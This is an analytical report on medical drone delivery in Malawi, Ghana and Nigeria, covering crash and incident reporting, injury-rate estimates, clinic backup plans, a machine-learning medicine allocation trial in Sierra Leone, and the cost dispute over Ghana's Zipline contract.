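The people Wang interviewed remembered the crashes. Villagers had watched a burning drone fall while a team ran towards it with fire extinguishers. Some blamed witches or God, and others feared the fire would spread across the island. They also worried about infection, because the drones carried sputum from tuberculosis patients. Staff sealed the samples in three layers of packaging, but a magnet was enough to open the cargo box, so a crash could have scattered the packaged samples, which had patients'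 names on them.

Pilots and ground staff said that the drone lost contact for about ten minutes when it crossed the lake, and that lost signals had caused accidents in this project and earlier ones. After one crash, the service stopped and the islands went back to sending samples by passenger boat. The USAID report attributes longer waits for test results in September to a gap between the two drone companies. That gap may be the same interruption.

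Both accounts can be true, since a drone can burn without hurting anyone or damaging private property. But a ministry that read only the project's figures would not have learned about the fire. If the burning drone and the one in the lake were the only crashes, the project had one crash for every 214 scheduled flights. District and ministry health officials told Wang that every drone project so far had "ended in a crash".

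Wang's interviews are less reliable on numbers. A pilot said the drones had covered about 30,000 kilometres in just over 90 hours, which implies an average speed of more than 300 kilometres per hour. The aircraft averaged 83 kilometres per hour, and the USAID report gives a total distance of 19,750 kilometres for the whole project. Using the pilot's distance to calculate crashes per kilometre would therefore understate the crash rate.

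Health ministry staff also told Wang that the first drone company to arrive in Malawi had an aircraft crash almost immediately "and even injured a villager". This is only a recollection, without a date or company name. Still, the account, which became public because a researcher happened to ask, would be the only reported injury from a medical drone in Malawi.

### Dawu, February 2020: a crash or a test?

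On 7 February 2020, GhanaWeb reported that a Zipline drone delivering medical supplies had crashed in the Mampong-Dawu valley in Ghana's Eastern Region and that disaster officials had recovered it. Pulse Ghana's *Zipline's blood drone crashes in Dawu* added that the cause was unknown, nobody was hurt and the drone had no major damage.

Zipline issued a statement the same day about safety tests of a new, faster drone. According to Starr FM, the company said that a test from its Mpanya centre the day before had ended in a successful parachute landing, and that any such landings people saw were part of what made the service safe. Class FM's *Zipline begins safety testing of new high-performance drones* dates the test to Thursday 6 February.

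The location makes it harder to match the two accounts. Mpanya is near the town of Mampong in the Ashanti Region. The Eastern Region has its own Mampong and Dawu, nearly 200 kilometres away. Zipline's drones in Ghana had a round-trip range of 160 kilometres, according to Class FM's *Zipline starts test flights for medical drones*. A drone from Mpanya would not normally have flown as far as the Eastern Region towns, although the new model could fly further.

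A local blog resolves the conflict. OMONO TV's *A DR0NE FROM MAMPONG ZIPLINE PARALANDS AT DAWU* (2020) places the landing at a Dawu in the Ashanti Region and reports that Zipline's country director said it was part of the tests. The national outlets probably confused the two Mampongs. However, the director's explanation matches the press statement almost word for word, and that statement does not mention Dawu. The two accounts very likely describe the same landing, but the link depends on one blog.

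It is harder to tell whether Zipline planned the landing. The company had told Ghanaians in 2019 to expect parachute landings at least once a week while it tested new centres and routes, so a test is plausible. Pulse Ghana reported that the drone was carrying medical supplies, which would be odd on a test flight, but a reporter could easily have assumed there were supplies on board. The best evidence would be a message sent to the aviation authority before take-off with the time and place of the planned landing, because a statement issued the next day can't show what the company intended.

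### Three ways to count a parachute landing

The usual international definition of an aircraft accident requires a death or serious injury, damage that needs major repair, or a missing aircraft. By that definition, the Dawu incident was probably not an accident. Even a harder landing might not count, because Zipline builds its drones from parts that break on impact and are quick to replace. The SORA risk assessment is stricter and counts every unplanned parachute descent as a loss of control, and a resident who sees an aircraft fall into a field is likely to call it a crash.

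Suppose a new centre makes 5,000 flights, ten of which end under a parachute. Seven are planned tests, two are responses to bad weather, and one follows a motor failure and wrecks the drone. The centre could report any of these rates:

| What it counts | Number | Rate per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with major damage | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unplanned parachute landings | 3 | 0.6 |
| All parachute landings | 10 | 2 |

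All three rates are accurate, but the highest is ten times the lowest. A ministry comparing two operators has to make sure both count the same thing.

Some flights belong in more than one category. When Zipline's engineers cut power to a motor in March 2025, they planned the motor failure but not the parachute landing that followed, which DroneDJ noted caused no property damage. The flight was both a test and a loss of control, so useful information would be lost if the reporting form made the company choose one. Zipline tells customers that a parachute landing is "part of our safety system working", which is fair, but the system was responding to a fault that the authority should know about.

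### Who has to be told, and when

Malawi requires operators to report any incident to the Department of Civil Aviation within 48 hours, on a standard form, according to USAID. In its last phase, the Lake Malawi project set itself a 24-hour limit and allowed staff to send further details later. The project's rule is a good one because the authority hears about an incident before anyone has settled on an explanation.

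The sample contract in the same report allows 72 hours for the first report, then requires an update every 96 hours until the matter is resolved. A company that took the full 72 hours would miss the legal deadline by a day. The two limits may date from different times, since people told Wang that Malawi had no official drone safety regulations when the project was flying. A buyer can avoid the problem by writing "within the legal limit, and never later than 24 hours" into the contract.

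In Ghana, the Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation and Prevention Bureau (AIB Ghana) handles accidents under Act 1028 of 2020, which was passed after the Dawu landing. AIB Ghana's *The Investigative Process* describes the bureau's work from evidence collection onward, but not who must report an accident or how soon. An operator has to find its deadline in the Act and the 2023 regulations. Clinics would also benefit from a phone number to call if they see a drone come down.

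The page doesn't mention drones either. But the bureau follows international conventions, which cover unmanned aircraft that have a design or operating approval. An approved delivery service should therefore fall within its remit, at least for accidents serious enough to meet the definition.

The bureau publishes its final reports and tracks what happens to its recommendations. Before publication, the people and companies involved have 5 to 28 working days to comment on a draft, or longer if they are based overseas. Leaking the draft may be a crime. This confidentiality protects a company from unfair early findings, but it can also leave the public with only the company's version for a long time. It is unclear whether the bureau has published a report on a medical drone.

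An accident in Ireland shows what such a report can add. On 4 June 2023, a drone on a routine delivery to a customer in Balbriggan, near Dublin, hit a building as it descended. It released its parachute and landed, badly damaged, in a clear area beside the building. Nobody reported an injury, but Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit still investigated, and anyone can now download its report, *Accident involving an Unmanned Aircraft, MNA GEN 3.8, at Balbriggan, Co. Dublin* (2026).

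The Irish crash did about as much harm as the one in Lilongwe, but it led to a numbered report giving the date, place and aircraft type. The report took almost three years, by which time the operator may have replaced that model. A short public notice soon after a crash would help people who live under the route.

Rwanda's army announced a drone accident and the resulting injuries on the day they happened, 16 September 2025 (Rwanda Defence Force's *RDF SMALL UNMANNED AERIAL VEHICLE ACCIDENT IN RUTSIRO DISTRICT*). Bad weather had diverted the small drone from a training exercise, and it came down and injured three students, according to The New Times' *RDF explains drone incident in Rutsiro*. This was not a medical flight, but a medical operator could publish the same facts just as quickly.

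### What a record without injuries would prove

AVweb's *Drone Deliveries Saving Lives in Rwanda* credits Zipline with more than 500,000 medical flights and no injuries on the ground. The article summarises a YouTube video, which is weak evidence for that claim. There is also no good public evidence that the company's two million deliveries worldwide were free of injuries.

Suppose each delivery has the same small chance, p, of injuring someone. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which two million deliveries would still have a one in 20 chance of passing without an injury:

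(1 − p)^2,000,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/2,000,000

That is 1.5 injuries per million deliveries. The result depends on every injury reaching the record. If only a share, r, of them does, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(2,000,000 × r)

If one injury in ten is reported, the limit is 15 per million, or 30 injuries in two million deliveries. Each injury would then have a 90% chance of going unreported, so the chance that all 30 would go unreported is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

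The table gives the upper limit in injuries per million flights.

| Record without a reported injury | All injuries reach the record | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 428 flights, as scheduled on Lake Malawi | 7,000 | 14,000 | 70,000 |
| 500,000 flights, as claimed for Rwanda | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 million deliveries, if none caused an injury | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |

The Lake Malawi project's record is therefore compatible with an injury rate as high as one in 143 flights, even if its reporting was perfect. For a large operator, the quality of reporting matters more than one additional injury. A single confirmed injury in two million deliveries would raise the upper limit on the injury rate from 1.5 to about 2.4 per million, while poor reporting could raise it tenfold.

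How often people report an injury must also depend on how serious it is. If a drone killed someone, the death would probably become public, so the limit for deaths may be close to 1.5. A bruise from a falling box might never become known outside the clinic.

The two million deliveries also include different kinds of flights. According to *Zipline (drone delivery company)*, the company had flown 70 million miles by its millionth delivery in April 2024 and 120 million by its two millionth in January 2026. The average distance per delivery therefore fell from about 70 miles in the first million to 50 in the second, as the company began short home deliveries with a different aircraft. Those home deliveries provide little evidence about the risk from a long-range drone over Ghana.

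An authority can estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose an operator's log has 40 landings away from base, a survey of clinics and village leaders finds 20, and 10 appear on both. The log includes half of the landings found by the survey, so it probably includes about half of all landings, which would put the total at about 80. The real total could be higher because dramatic landings are more likely to appear on both lists, but even a rough estimate would be better than assuming the log is complete.

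### What a public register should contain

With a public register, health ministries could compare operators and researchers could check claims such as "no injuries". The cases above suggest what each entry should include.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Entry number, and whether anyone has verified it | Keeps out hoaxes and duplicate reports |
| Date, time and map coordinates | Would have separated the two Dawus |
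| Operator, aircraft model and software version | Shows whether other drones share the fault |
| Purpose of the flight, and any landing planned before take-off | Separates a planned test from a fault |
| How the flight ended, and what triggered the fallback | Avoids an argument over the word "crash" |
| Injuries, fire and damage, including "none" | Distinguishes no harm from no information |
| Cargo, its condition and any infectious material | Tells clinics and residents what to do |
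| Whether the patient's order arrived another way | Records the effect on care |
| Cause, and who determined it | Shows whether anyone independent checked |
| Who reported the incident, and when | Reveals late reports |
| Link to the investigation, or the reason there was none | Stops a promised inquiry from disappearing |

The register should leave out the names of patients and pilots. It needs each operator's monthly flights and flying hours, because nobody can calculate incident rates without them.

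The authority should expect many entries. If a drone really leaves every 50 seconds in Rwanda and one flight in 2,000 ends in a parachute landing, there would be about 315 of these landings a year, or nearly one a day. A small authority can't investigate them all, but the operator's software could file the basic facts automatically. Inspectors could then check a sample against what clinic staff remember, and save full investigations for landings that hurt someone, started a fire or have no clear cause.

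## Keeping clinics supplied when the delivery system fails

A clinic can go without medicine even when every drone works. The warehouse may be empty, a storm may have grounded the fleet, or the nurse may have no phone signal to place an order. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from researchers who visited clinics and warehouses in Ghana and Nigeria.

### When the warehouse is empty

Burchardt and Umlauf's *Where is the bottleneck?* (2023) draws on fieldwork in Ghana between 2020 and 2022. The researchers interviewed officials at the national health and blood services, visited two of the regional medical stores that supply clinics by road, and watched staff handle orders at two Zipline centres. Such fieldwork is useful for showing how people use a service, but it can't establish how common each problem was nationally.

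The head of blood services at a large regional hospital described an urgent request for O-negative blood. Zipline replied that it had none and promised to notify the hospital when it restocked, but the head of blood services never saw a notice. The patient survived. At one Zipline centre, the researchers found only about six bags of the most common blood types in its expensive refrigerators. The national blood service blamed the shortage on the pandemic, which had discouraged donors.

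Zipline tried to help by collecting blood for the national service, but this competed with the hospital for donors. When the hospital's team visited a vocational school to collect donations, it learned that Zipline had been there the week before. The hospital normally collected enough for its needs and kept a list of local people with rare blood types to call in an emergency. That list is a good backup because it doesn't require an aircraft or a warehouse, but a national campaign may reach those donors first.

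Medicines ran out too. One health worker said that on a normal day Zipline could supply 60 to 65% of what the clinic ordered. Patients had to look for the rest themselves.

### Emergency orders spent on cough medicine

Ghana's contract limited drones to emergencies so that they would not compete with road deliveries. But Zipline also offered restocking and scheduled deliveries, and clinics used them heavily. At one busy centre with about 4,000 flights a month, antimalarials made up roughly 25% of deliveries, and cough medicine, painkillers and antibiotics about 15% each. Blood made up less than 5%, oxytocin about 3%, and antivenom about 0.05%, or two flights a month.

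This demand emptied the distribution centres, so regional health directorates capped each clinic's monthly orders, which left some clinics with no orders for emergencies later in the month. In 2022 the Upper East region also drew up a blacklist of clinics it accused of misusing the service. A ban like this may punish the wrong people, because a snakebite patient has no control over how the clinic ordered painkillers.

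Burchardt and Umlauf classified products rather than patients to reach their figure of 80% non-emergency deliveries. An antimalarial is a routine medicine, but if a clinic has none, a child with malaria needs it delivered that day. Some of the pharmacists they interviewed argued this. The figure is therefore good evidence that clinics used drones for routine supply, but not that 80% of the orders could have waited.

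A directorate could avoid much of the harm by exempting blood, oxytocin and antivenom from the cap. Together they made up about 8% of flights, so the exemption would add little traffic, and a clinic that abused it would be easy to spot.

### One course of antivenom on the shelf

A hospital pharmacist told the researchers that the hospital used to receive antivenom in bulk and keep it on site, but staff now had to call for a drone. Zipline presents smaller clinic stocks as a benefit, which is reasonable for rare items. Suppose each of 100 clinics treats an average of two snakebites a quarter, at random times. To be 98% sure of having enough, each clinic would need five courses of antivenom, or 500 in total. A central store would need only about 230 for the same certainty, because busy quarters at some clinics are usually offset by quiet ones at others.

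The disadvantage appears when flights stop. Over three days, the chance that a given clinic sees at least one snakebite is:

1 − e^(−2 × 3/90) ≈ 6.4%

With central storage alone, about six of the 100 clinics would have a patient they could not treat during the three days. If each clinic kept one course, someone would go untreated only if a second snakebite occurred within the three days, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening at any given clinic. Even if the central store kept all 230 of its courses, the total stock would be 330. Keeping one course at each clinic, with a drone to replace it, is therefore much safer than central storage alone and still cheaper than fully stocking every clinic.

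### Kaduna, Cross River and Bayelsa

The Nigeria Governors' Forum's *Best Practice Case Study* (2023) covers the three Nigerian states that use Zipline. Its investigators reviewed documents, interviewed officials and staff, and observed deliveries. They concluded that drones had made supplies steadily available and had "undoubtedly reduced mortality", but acknowledged that none of the states had data to show this. Their observations at two clinics in Kaduna, both within about 10 kilometres of Zipline's base, are more useful.

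At the clinic nearest the base, the investigators found vaccines in a carrier without ice on a table in the waiting area. A drone had brought them the day before for an immunisation session. The clinic had no refrigerator, the drone could not take the leftovers back, and the officer in charge had no plan for them. The vaccines could go to waste, or a health worker could later give a child one that no longer works. The larger clinic nearby had a solar refrigerator, so the investigators recommended that it store vaccines for both.

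The larger clinic placed about seven drone orders a day, which arrived within 15 to 18 minutes. Its staff recalled three to five emergencies in the previous month, so about 2% of the month's roughly 210 orders were urgent. The staff had forecast their needs when supplies came by road, but now ordered as patients arrived. Under the scheme the study describes, a clinic with good road access should get routine supplies by road, and use a drone only in an emergency when neither it nor a nearby clinic has the item. Both clinics were near a paved road, but Zipline was making routine deliveries to them.

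The investigators also identified failures that had little to do with the clinics' habits:

- **No-fly zones.** The Zaria area has five or six military or security sites that drones must avoid. A ministry can identify the clinics behind such sites before it signs a contract, and plan to serve them by road.
- **Lost communications.** Clinics can order through an app, a toll-free number, WhatsApp or Telegram, but all of these need a working phone network. The governments of Katsina and Zamfara states once switched off mobile service during military operations. Some remote clinics also struggle to charge a phone.
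- **Heavy orders.** A drone carries about 1.7 kilograms. The study gives the example of a clinic that needs three one-litre bottles of intravenous fluid and half a kilogram of other medicines, and counts two flights. It would actually take three, because each drone could carry only one bottle.
- **No return flights.** Zipline's drones can't collect a faulty batch, a wrong order or a laboratory sample from a clinic.

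Bad weather is a particular problem because it can stop the backup as well. The study reports that floods cut some clinics off by road in the rainy season, when storms are also most likely to ground drones.

### What the evaluations found

How much patients lose when drone deliveries stop depends on how much the deliveries were helping them. IDinsight's *Measuring Zipline's Impact on Health Access, Availability, and Supply Chain in Ghana* (2022), funded by the Gates Foundation, is the least tied to Zipline of the main Ghanaian evaluations. IDinsight, a research organisation, surveyed clinics in late 2019 and early 2020 and again in 2021, comparing 107 that Zipline served with 112 similar clinics outside its range.

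Over three months, the clinics without drones lacked the average product for about 45 days, and the clinics with drones lacked it for about 40. These averages cover all 18 products that IDinsight tracked, including ones that a clinic chose not to stock. For products that clinics did stock, the drones cut the time out of stock from about 14 days to 11, though this result was less certain.

The difference was much larger for two emergencies, severe malaria and snakebites. Clinics without drones had no treatment available for 41% of the malaria cases and 73% of the snakebites, compared with 15% and 31% at clinics with drones. IDinsight calls the malaria difference a 37% decrease, but it is a 63% decrease, since 15% is 37% of 41%. Even so, both groups referred patients elsewhere for lack of medicine about equally often.

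IDinsight did not assign clinics at random, and its matching dropped almost half of its original clinics. The sample also had more clinics near towns than Zipline's later network, and few that depended entirely on Zipline. A remote clinic could therefore lose more than these averages suggest, especially if it has since reduced its own stock.

**Vaccines in Western North.** Kremer, Haruna and colleagues (2023), in *An impact assessment of the use of aerial logistics to improve access*, reported much larger benefits. They used past records to compare areas with and without aerial delivery, and surveyed health workers. According to a summary by Adjei-Banuah and colleagues, vaccination coverage rose by 13 to 37.5 percentage points, stock-outs were 30% shorter, and missed opportunities to vaccinate fell by 44%. The 2023 paper's first four authors have Zipline email addresses.

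These gains are hard to reconcile with IDinsight's finding that even clinics without drones lacked vaccines on fewer than 1% of days. The two studies covered different areas, but ending such rare shortages could hardly raise coverage by 13 points. Coverage also depends on knowing how many children live in an area, and the Western North study listed inaccurate population counts among its obstacles.

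It also reports a puzzling 42% fall in diarrhoea cases among children aged five to nine, or about 430 fewer a year. Children receive the rotavirus vaccine, the main one against diarrhoea, as infants, and anyone aged five or over in 2022 was born before Zipline began flying in Ghana in 2019. The drones could have helped these children only indirectly, for example by protecting their younger siblings. The estimate of 727 potential lives saved exceeds the annual fall in cases, so it must come mostly from something else.

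*A mixed method impact assessment of the use of aerial logistics* (Kremer, Haruna and colleagues, 2025) reports the 56% fall in maternal deaths in Ashanti, using data from 2017 to 2022. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, gives the sample as 191 facilities, but its breakdown of 99 with drones and 91 without adds up to 190. According to Zipline's *Delivering trust*, the company wrote the study with the Ghana Health Service.

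The number of deaths behind the percentage is small. Ospina-Fadul, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Aerial Logistics for Maternal and Newborn Health*, report 28 maternal deaths at the served facilities in 2021 and 2022. With so few, the underlying level of risk could plausibly correspond to anything from 19 to 40 deaths. They estimate that there would have been 64 without drones, but that number is not separate evidence, because they calculated it from the 56% reduction:

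28 / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 64

The Ashanti study also found that referrals more than tripled. The direction of those referrals matters more than the exact size of the fall in deaths. If the served clinics sent more women with complications to other hospitals, some deaths may have been recorded there instead. The fall is more impressive if the served hospitals received more of these women from other clinics.

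Ospina-Fadul and colleagues, who include Zipline staff, estimate a cost of $3,073 per premature death averted. They assume drones averted about 130 deaths, including 94 newborn deaths that they estimated with a model. But the Ashanti study found no significant change in newborn deaths. If only the other 36 deaths, all of mothers, are counted, the cost rises to about $11,000 per death averted. Drones might still be worth that much, but a ministry should know which estimate it is relying on.

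A randomised trial could settle several of these doubts, because neither the company nor the ministry would choose which clinics got drones first. In December 2022, USAID awarded Swoop Aero $1.5 million, partly for a trial in Malawi that would be the first randomised trial of drone transport. VillageReach's *Drones for Health in Malawi* lists a baseline report and a presentation on the programme's operations, both from 2023, but no results on supplies or health. The programme had by then made more than 6,000 flights to 55 facilities, so the missing results are not due to a lack of flights.

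### A plan for days without drones

No single backup covers every failure. The evidence from Ghana and Nigeria suggests that a continuity plan needs stock at the clinic, a second delivery method, someone with the authority to switch to it, and practice using the plan.

| Failure | Backup |
|---|---|
| The distribution centre has none of an item | A nearby clinic that has agreed to share |
| A storm grounds the drones and floods the road | Stock already at the clinic |
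| The phone network is down | A motorcycle that visits on fixed days with a standard box |
| The clinic's refrigerator fails | A cold box with ice, and a named clinic that has space |
| The hospital needs a rare blood type | A list of local donors |
| The operator stops flying, as Zipline did at three Ghanaian centres in 2025 | A road service that the ministry has kept running |

**Buffer stock.** The amount a clinic needs depends mainly on how quickly the backup arrives:

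buffer = daily use × days until the backup delivers

Ghana's regional medical stores take 8 to 21 days to fill an order, according to IDinsight. A clinic that treats five malaria patients a day would need 105 courses to cover the longest wait. If a motorcycle could reach the clinic within two days, ten courses would be enough on average, plus a few for a busy week. Paying for a faster road service lets clinics store less medicine and throw less away.

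The ministry has to keep paying for the road service as a backup, even though this will look wasteful in years when the drones work well. Managers at Ghana's regional stores already feared that drones would create a parallel supply chain. If drones take over most deliveries, drivers may leave and vehicles may go unrepaired, so the road service may not be available when clinics need it.

The backup plan should name one person, such as a district pharmacist, who has the authority and the fuel money to send a vehicle without asking the operator or the ministry. The operator shouldn't make this decision alone, because it may prefer to wait for the weather to clear. If the drive takes two hours, as it typically did for blood in Rwanda, and the hospital waits an hour for a storm to pass before sending a car, the blood will arrive after three hours. For urgent blood, the named person should send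 the car immediately and call it back if a drone takes off. The plan should also name a deputy and set out what happens if neither person can be reached by phone.

Twice a year, without warning, the ministry could run a drill in which a clinic has to order an emergency item without the app or the drones. The ministry would time how long the item takes to reach the ward and check that it arrives usable, with cold goods still cold. A drill would also reveal faults such as a dead motorcycle battery or a wrong phone number before a patient needed the delivery.

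### Software that decides which clinic gets what

Better forecasts could prevent some shortages before a backup is needed. In Sierra Leone, the government uses machine learning to divide free medicines for pregnant women and young children among public clinics. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania developed with the National Medical Supplies Agency.

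The agency distributes these medicines once a quarter. It used to rely on a spreadsheet that assumed demand would match the average of the previous three months, so it missed seasonal changes such as malaria in the rainy season. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, while some clinics had more than they could use. The new system works in four steps:

1. It collects each clinic's monthly consumption and the amount of stock in the central warehouses.
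2. It discards records that don't add up, such as a closing balance that doesn't match the opening balance plus deliveries, minus what staff dispensed.
3. It predicts demand with a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The model learns from all the clinics together, so it can apply a pattern from well-documented clinics to those with few records. It also uses population estimates where records are poor, and gives more weight to places that are likely to run short.
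4. It divides the available stock to make the expected unmet demand as small as possible.

In mathematical terms, the last step minimises the expected value of:

Σ max(demand − allocation − stock already there, 0)

If a hospital has a 30% chance of needing one more box and a small clinic has a 10% chance, moving a box from the clinic to the hospital reduces the expected shortage by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 boxes. The software keeps moving boxes this way until every facility that receives a share has about the same chance of running short. It counts every box of a medicine equally, whether a patient could buy the same medicine next door or would have to walk all day to find it.

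### The trial in five districts

From June to August 2023, the government used the software in five of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. Chung and colleagues compared changes in consumption of the medicines at 312 facilities there with changes at 746 elsewhere, giving more weight to comparison facilities whose earlier trends resembled those in the trial districts. Consumption was 19% higher than they estimated it would have been without the software. Most of their alternative calculations gave a rise of 15% to 30%.

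Stock-outs fell by 4.6%, which could easily be chance. Chung and colleagues argue that stock-outs are a poor target, because a planner could reduce them by filling every small clinic and sending nothing to a few large hospitals. They are right, but a ministry that wants the software to prevent stock-outs has no good evidence yet that it will. Consumption rose by 36% at larger facilities and by a statistically insignificant 10% at smaller ones, the kind that drone services are often meant to reach.

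The trial is stronger than most of the drone evaluations because the government chose the districts at random. But it chose only five, and a local event such as a flood could affect all the facilities in one of them. The agency had also fixed the supplies for the other 11 districts first and given the remainder to the trial districts. If that remainder was unusually large, consumption would have risen whatever software divided it. Chung and colleagues were evaluating their own system. Reported consumption would also include any medicine that someone stole but recorded as dispensed.

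An earlier test on past data suggests that much simpler software might achieve a lot. The new system left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet, but only 27% less than a rule that divided stock in proportion to population. This implies that the population rule would have removed about 97% of the unmet demand left by the spreadsheet. The new system's gain in the field was far smaller than in the test, so these percentages should not be taken literally. Still, a ministry without machine-learning staff could reasonably try the population rule first.

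The government extended the system to the whole country in the third quarter of 2023 and now owns it. It costs $30 a month in server fees. In the fourth quarter, the government allocated no medicine because donors had sent so little.

### Who can overrule the software

Planners in the central agency and the districts can change any recommendation, and managers and district pharmacists reviewed the results before the agency finalised them. Planners made changes for reasons such as out-of-date data or wanting a larger reserve of an item, but they rarely departed far from the software's recommendations. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the software, agreement ranged from 0.89 to 1 across the districts, and planners in Tonkolili changed nothing.

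Complete agreement could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody checked them carefully. Chung and colleagues attribute the larger differences in Kono and Pujehun to logistical and communication problems, so they are weak evidence of whether planners can spot a mistake. An agency could test this by inserting a few deliberately wrong recommendations during a drill and counting how many the planners catch.

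The automatic checks catch bad arithmetic, but false numbers from a clinic will pass if they add up. The software also discards the highest 5% of values as probable typing errors, although a real outbreak could produce values that high. A district pharmacist who knows about an outbreak would have to override the forecast.

Stock-outs also make demand harder to forecast. The software excludes months with a stock-out from its training data, because a clinic with no medicine dispenses none, however many patients ask for it. This is sensible, but it leaves few usable records from a clinic that is always short, so that clinic's forecast relies more on other clinics' data and on population estimates, which come partly from a 2015 census.

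It is unclear whether anyone outside the project has audited the system, or whether planners have to record why they change a recommendation. The agency could start by logging the recommended amount, the final amount, who changed it and why, and how much was left at the end of the quarter. After a year, an auditor could see whether the planners' changes had sent medicine to clinics that needed it.

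## Auditing the contract and the operator's performance

A health ministry that pays for drone deliveries needs to know what it gets for the money and what it can do if it gets too little. Both questions became urgent in Ghana in late 2025, when Zipline began closing three of its six centres there over unpaid bills.

### How Ghana's dispute unfolded

Ghana signed its contract with Zipline in 2018, and flights began the following year. The contract is take-or-pay, so the government owes a fixed $88,000 a month for each centre however much it uses the service. For all six centres, the total is $528,000 a month, or about $6.3 million a year. The government awarded the contract without competing bids, according to MyJoyOnline (2025).

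According to Class FM's *Gov't reviewing operation terms with Zipline, not terminating contract* (2025), the current health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, says the minister at the time assured members of parliament that the service would not draw on public money. Ghanaian companies were supposed to fund it, according to Mensah's *Health Minister receives report on Zipline Medical Drone Service*, but the final contract required the government to pay.

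On 25 November 2025, the opposition MP Nana Ayew Afriye told parliament that the centres at Sefwi Wiawso, Krachi and Anum would start shutting down that day. He put the government's debt at 175 million cedis, according to *Three Zipline centres to halt operations over alleged government debt* (Arthur-Mensah, 2025). MyJoyOnline (2025) gives the figure as 174 million.

At about 11 cedis to the dollar, the debt was roughly $16 million, or 30 months of fees for all six centres. The government had been in office for less than 11 months. Even if it had paid nothing, about two-thirds of the debt would have dated from the previous government, unless the total included interest or other charges. Afriye's party ran that previous government.

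Akandoh answered his critics at a press briefing on 1 December. He said the ministry had met Zipline more than three times and wanted better terms, not an end to the service. By 12 December he had received a report from a technical task force, according to Homebase TV's *Health Minister receives report on Zipline drone delivery system* (2025). MyJoyOnline reported that the task force had looked at reliability, value for money, procurement, the contract, delivery systems in other countries, and health figures from before and during the drone service. These were sensible topics, but the news coverage contains none of the findings. The report also reached the minister 17 days after the closures began, too late to help decide which centres to keep.

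Zipline was still operating in Ghana in 2026. In *Can Ghana leapfrog healthcare?*, Zipline's country director, Daniel Kwaku Merki, describes a visit by 21 health leaders to the centre at Vobsi, in the north, on 28 July. In August he urged the government to extend the service nationwide, and in November allAfrica (2026) listed Ghana among the countries in Zipline's expansion plans. It remains unclear whether Zipline and the government have agreed on a new price, whether the government has paid its debt, and whether the three centres have reopened.

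### What the 12% and 4% measure

At the December briefing, Akandoh supported his case with two figures from a ministry review, 12% for hard-to-reach areas and 4% for emergencies. MyJoyOnline added them and reported that "a mere 16% of flights" served the purpose of the contract. That total is unreliable for two reasons.

One problem is double counting deliveries that were both emergencies and to hard-to-reach areas. Suppose a centre makes 1,000 deliveries, 120 of them to hard-to-reach areas and 40 of them emergencies. If all the emergencies were in hard-to-reach areas, 120 deliveries would fall into at least one category. If none were, 160 would. The correct share could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 16%.

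The two percentages also may not measure the same thing. Class FM and MyJoyOnline quote the minister describing both as shares of Zipline's "activities". But Rainbow Radio's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025) reports that 12% of the *areas served* were hard to reach and 4% of *deliveries* were emergencies. If Rainbow Radio is right, nobody can add the two without knowing how often each area orders. Hard-to-reach areas might make up 12% of the areas served but receive 30% of the deliveries, in which case 30% to 34% of deliveries would be emergencies, go to hard-to-reach areas, or both. If those areas received only 5% of deliveries, the range would be 5% to 9%.

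The 4% is also surprisingly low. At the busy centre that Burchardt and Umlauf studied a few years earlier, blood, oxytocin and antivenom alone made up about twice that share. The mix of orders may have changed since then, or the ministry may have counted only orders that clinics marked as urgent. Clinics should order blood before they run out, but under that definition those orders would count against the service.

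An auditor could settle most of this with one spreadsheet listing, for each order, the clinic, the item, the urgency the clinic stated, its remaining stock, and how long delivery by road would have taken. Anyone could then apply their own definition of an emergency and see how much the answer changed.

### Textbooks by drone

As evidence, the minister listed items the drones had carried, including condoms, mosquito nets, adhesive tape, blood donor cards, textbooks and school uniforms. Some of these are ordinary health supplies, since condoms prevent HIV and nets prevent malaria, but textbooks and uniforms are harder to justify.

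Rainbow Radio reports that such items made up most of the non-emergency deliveries, but the minister gave no quantities in the remarks it quotes. The claim also doesn't fit the earlier fieldwork. At the centre Burchardt and Umlauf studied, common medicines, blood and emergency drugs accounted for about 78% of deliveries, leaving 22% for everything else, including vaccines, nets and textbooks.

The government also bears some responsibility for the wider range of cargo. When the United States halted many of its aid programmes in early 2025, Ghana's health ministry asked Zipline to help keep essential supplies moving, according to Techpoint Africa's *Ghana turns to Zipline following disruptions to USAID supply chains*. That request can't explain the routine orders that researchers saw years earlier, but the ministry can't fairly ask for general deliveries and then complain that few of them are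 emergencies.

Merki's public defence of the drones is more about their cost than about what they carry. In Ghanaian Times' *Expand drone services to cut maternal deaths* (2026), he rejected the idea that drones are an extra expense, arguing that central storage reduces the amount of medicine that clinics waste. That is plausible, but the savings would have to be large to cover the six centres' fees. If drones saved 5% of the value of the medicines they handled, the centres would need to handle about $127 million of medicine a year. Merki also cited the Ashanti study of maternal deaths, which Zipline co-wrote.

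Supporters of cancellation have a reasonable argument about priorities. Mahama Ayariga, the majority leader in parliament, called the scheme a "mismanagement of public funds", and other critics would rather spend the money on basic health facilities, as MyJoyOnline reported. The government never compared the price with a competitor's, and a poor country could do a lot with $6.3 million a year.

The opposition replied that remote communities would lose access to blood and essential medicines. Ibrahim Adjei, who worked for the president whose government signed the contract, accepted that the terms could improve but urged the government to renegotiate rather than cancel (Boakye 2025). Both parties have an interest, since one signed the contract and the other now has to pay for it. Still, Adjei's position is close to the minister's, and the evidence supports renegotiation better than cancellation.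 The published figures show that the government may be overpaying for what it uses, but they don't show what the same deliveries would cost by road.

### What one delivery costs

Under a fixed fee, the cost of a delivery depends on how many the centre makes:

cost per delivery = monthly fee ÷ deliveries that month

The table uses Ghana's fee and, in the last column, the minister's figure of 4% for emergencies. It leaves out the price of the medicines.

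| Deliveries a month | Cost per delivery | Cost per emergency delivery, if the fee is for emergencies only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $176 | $4,400 |
| 2,000 | $44 | $1,100 |
| 4,000 | $22 | $550 |

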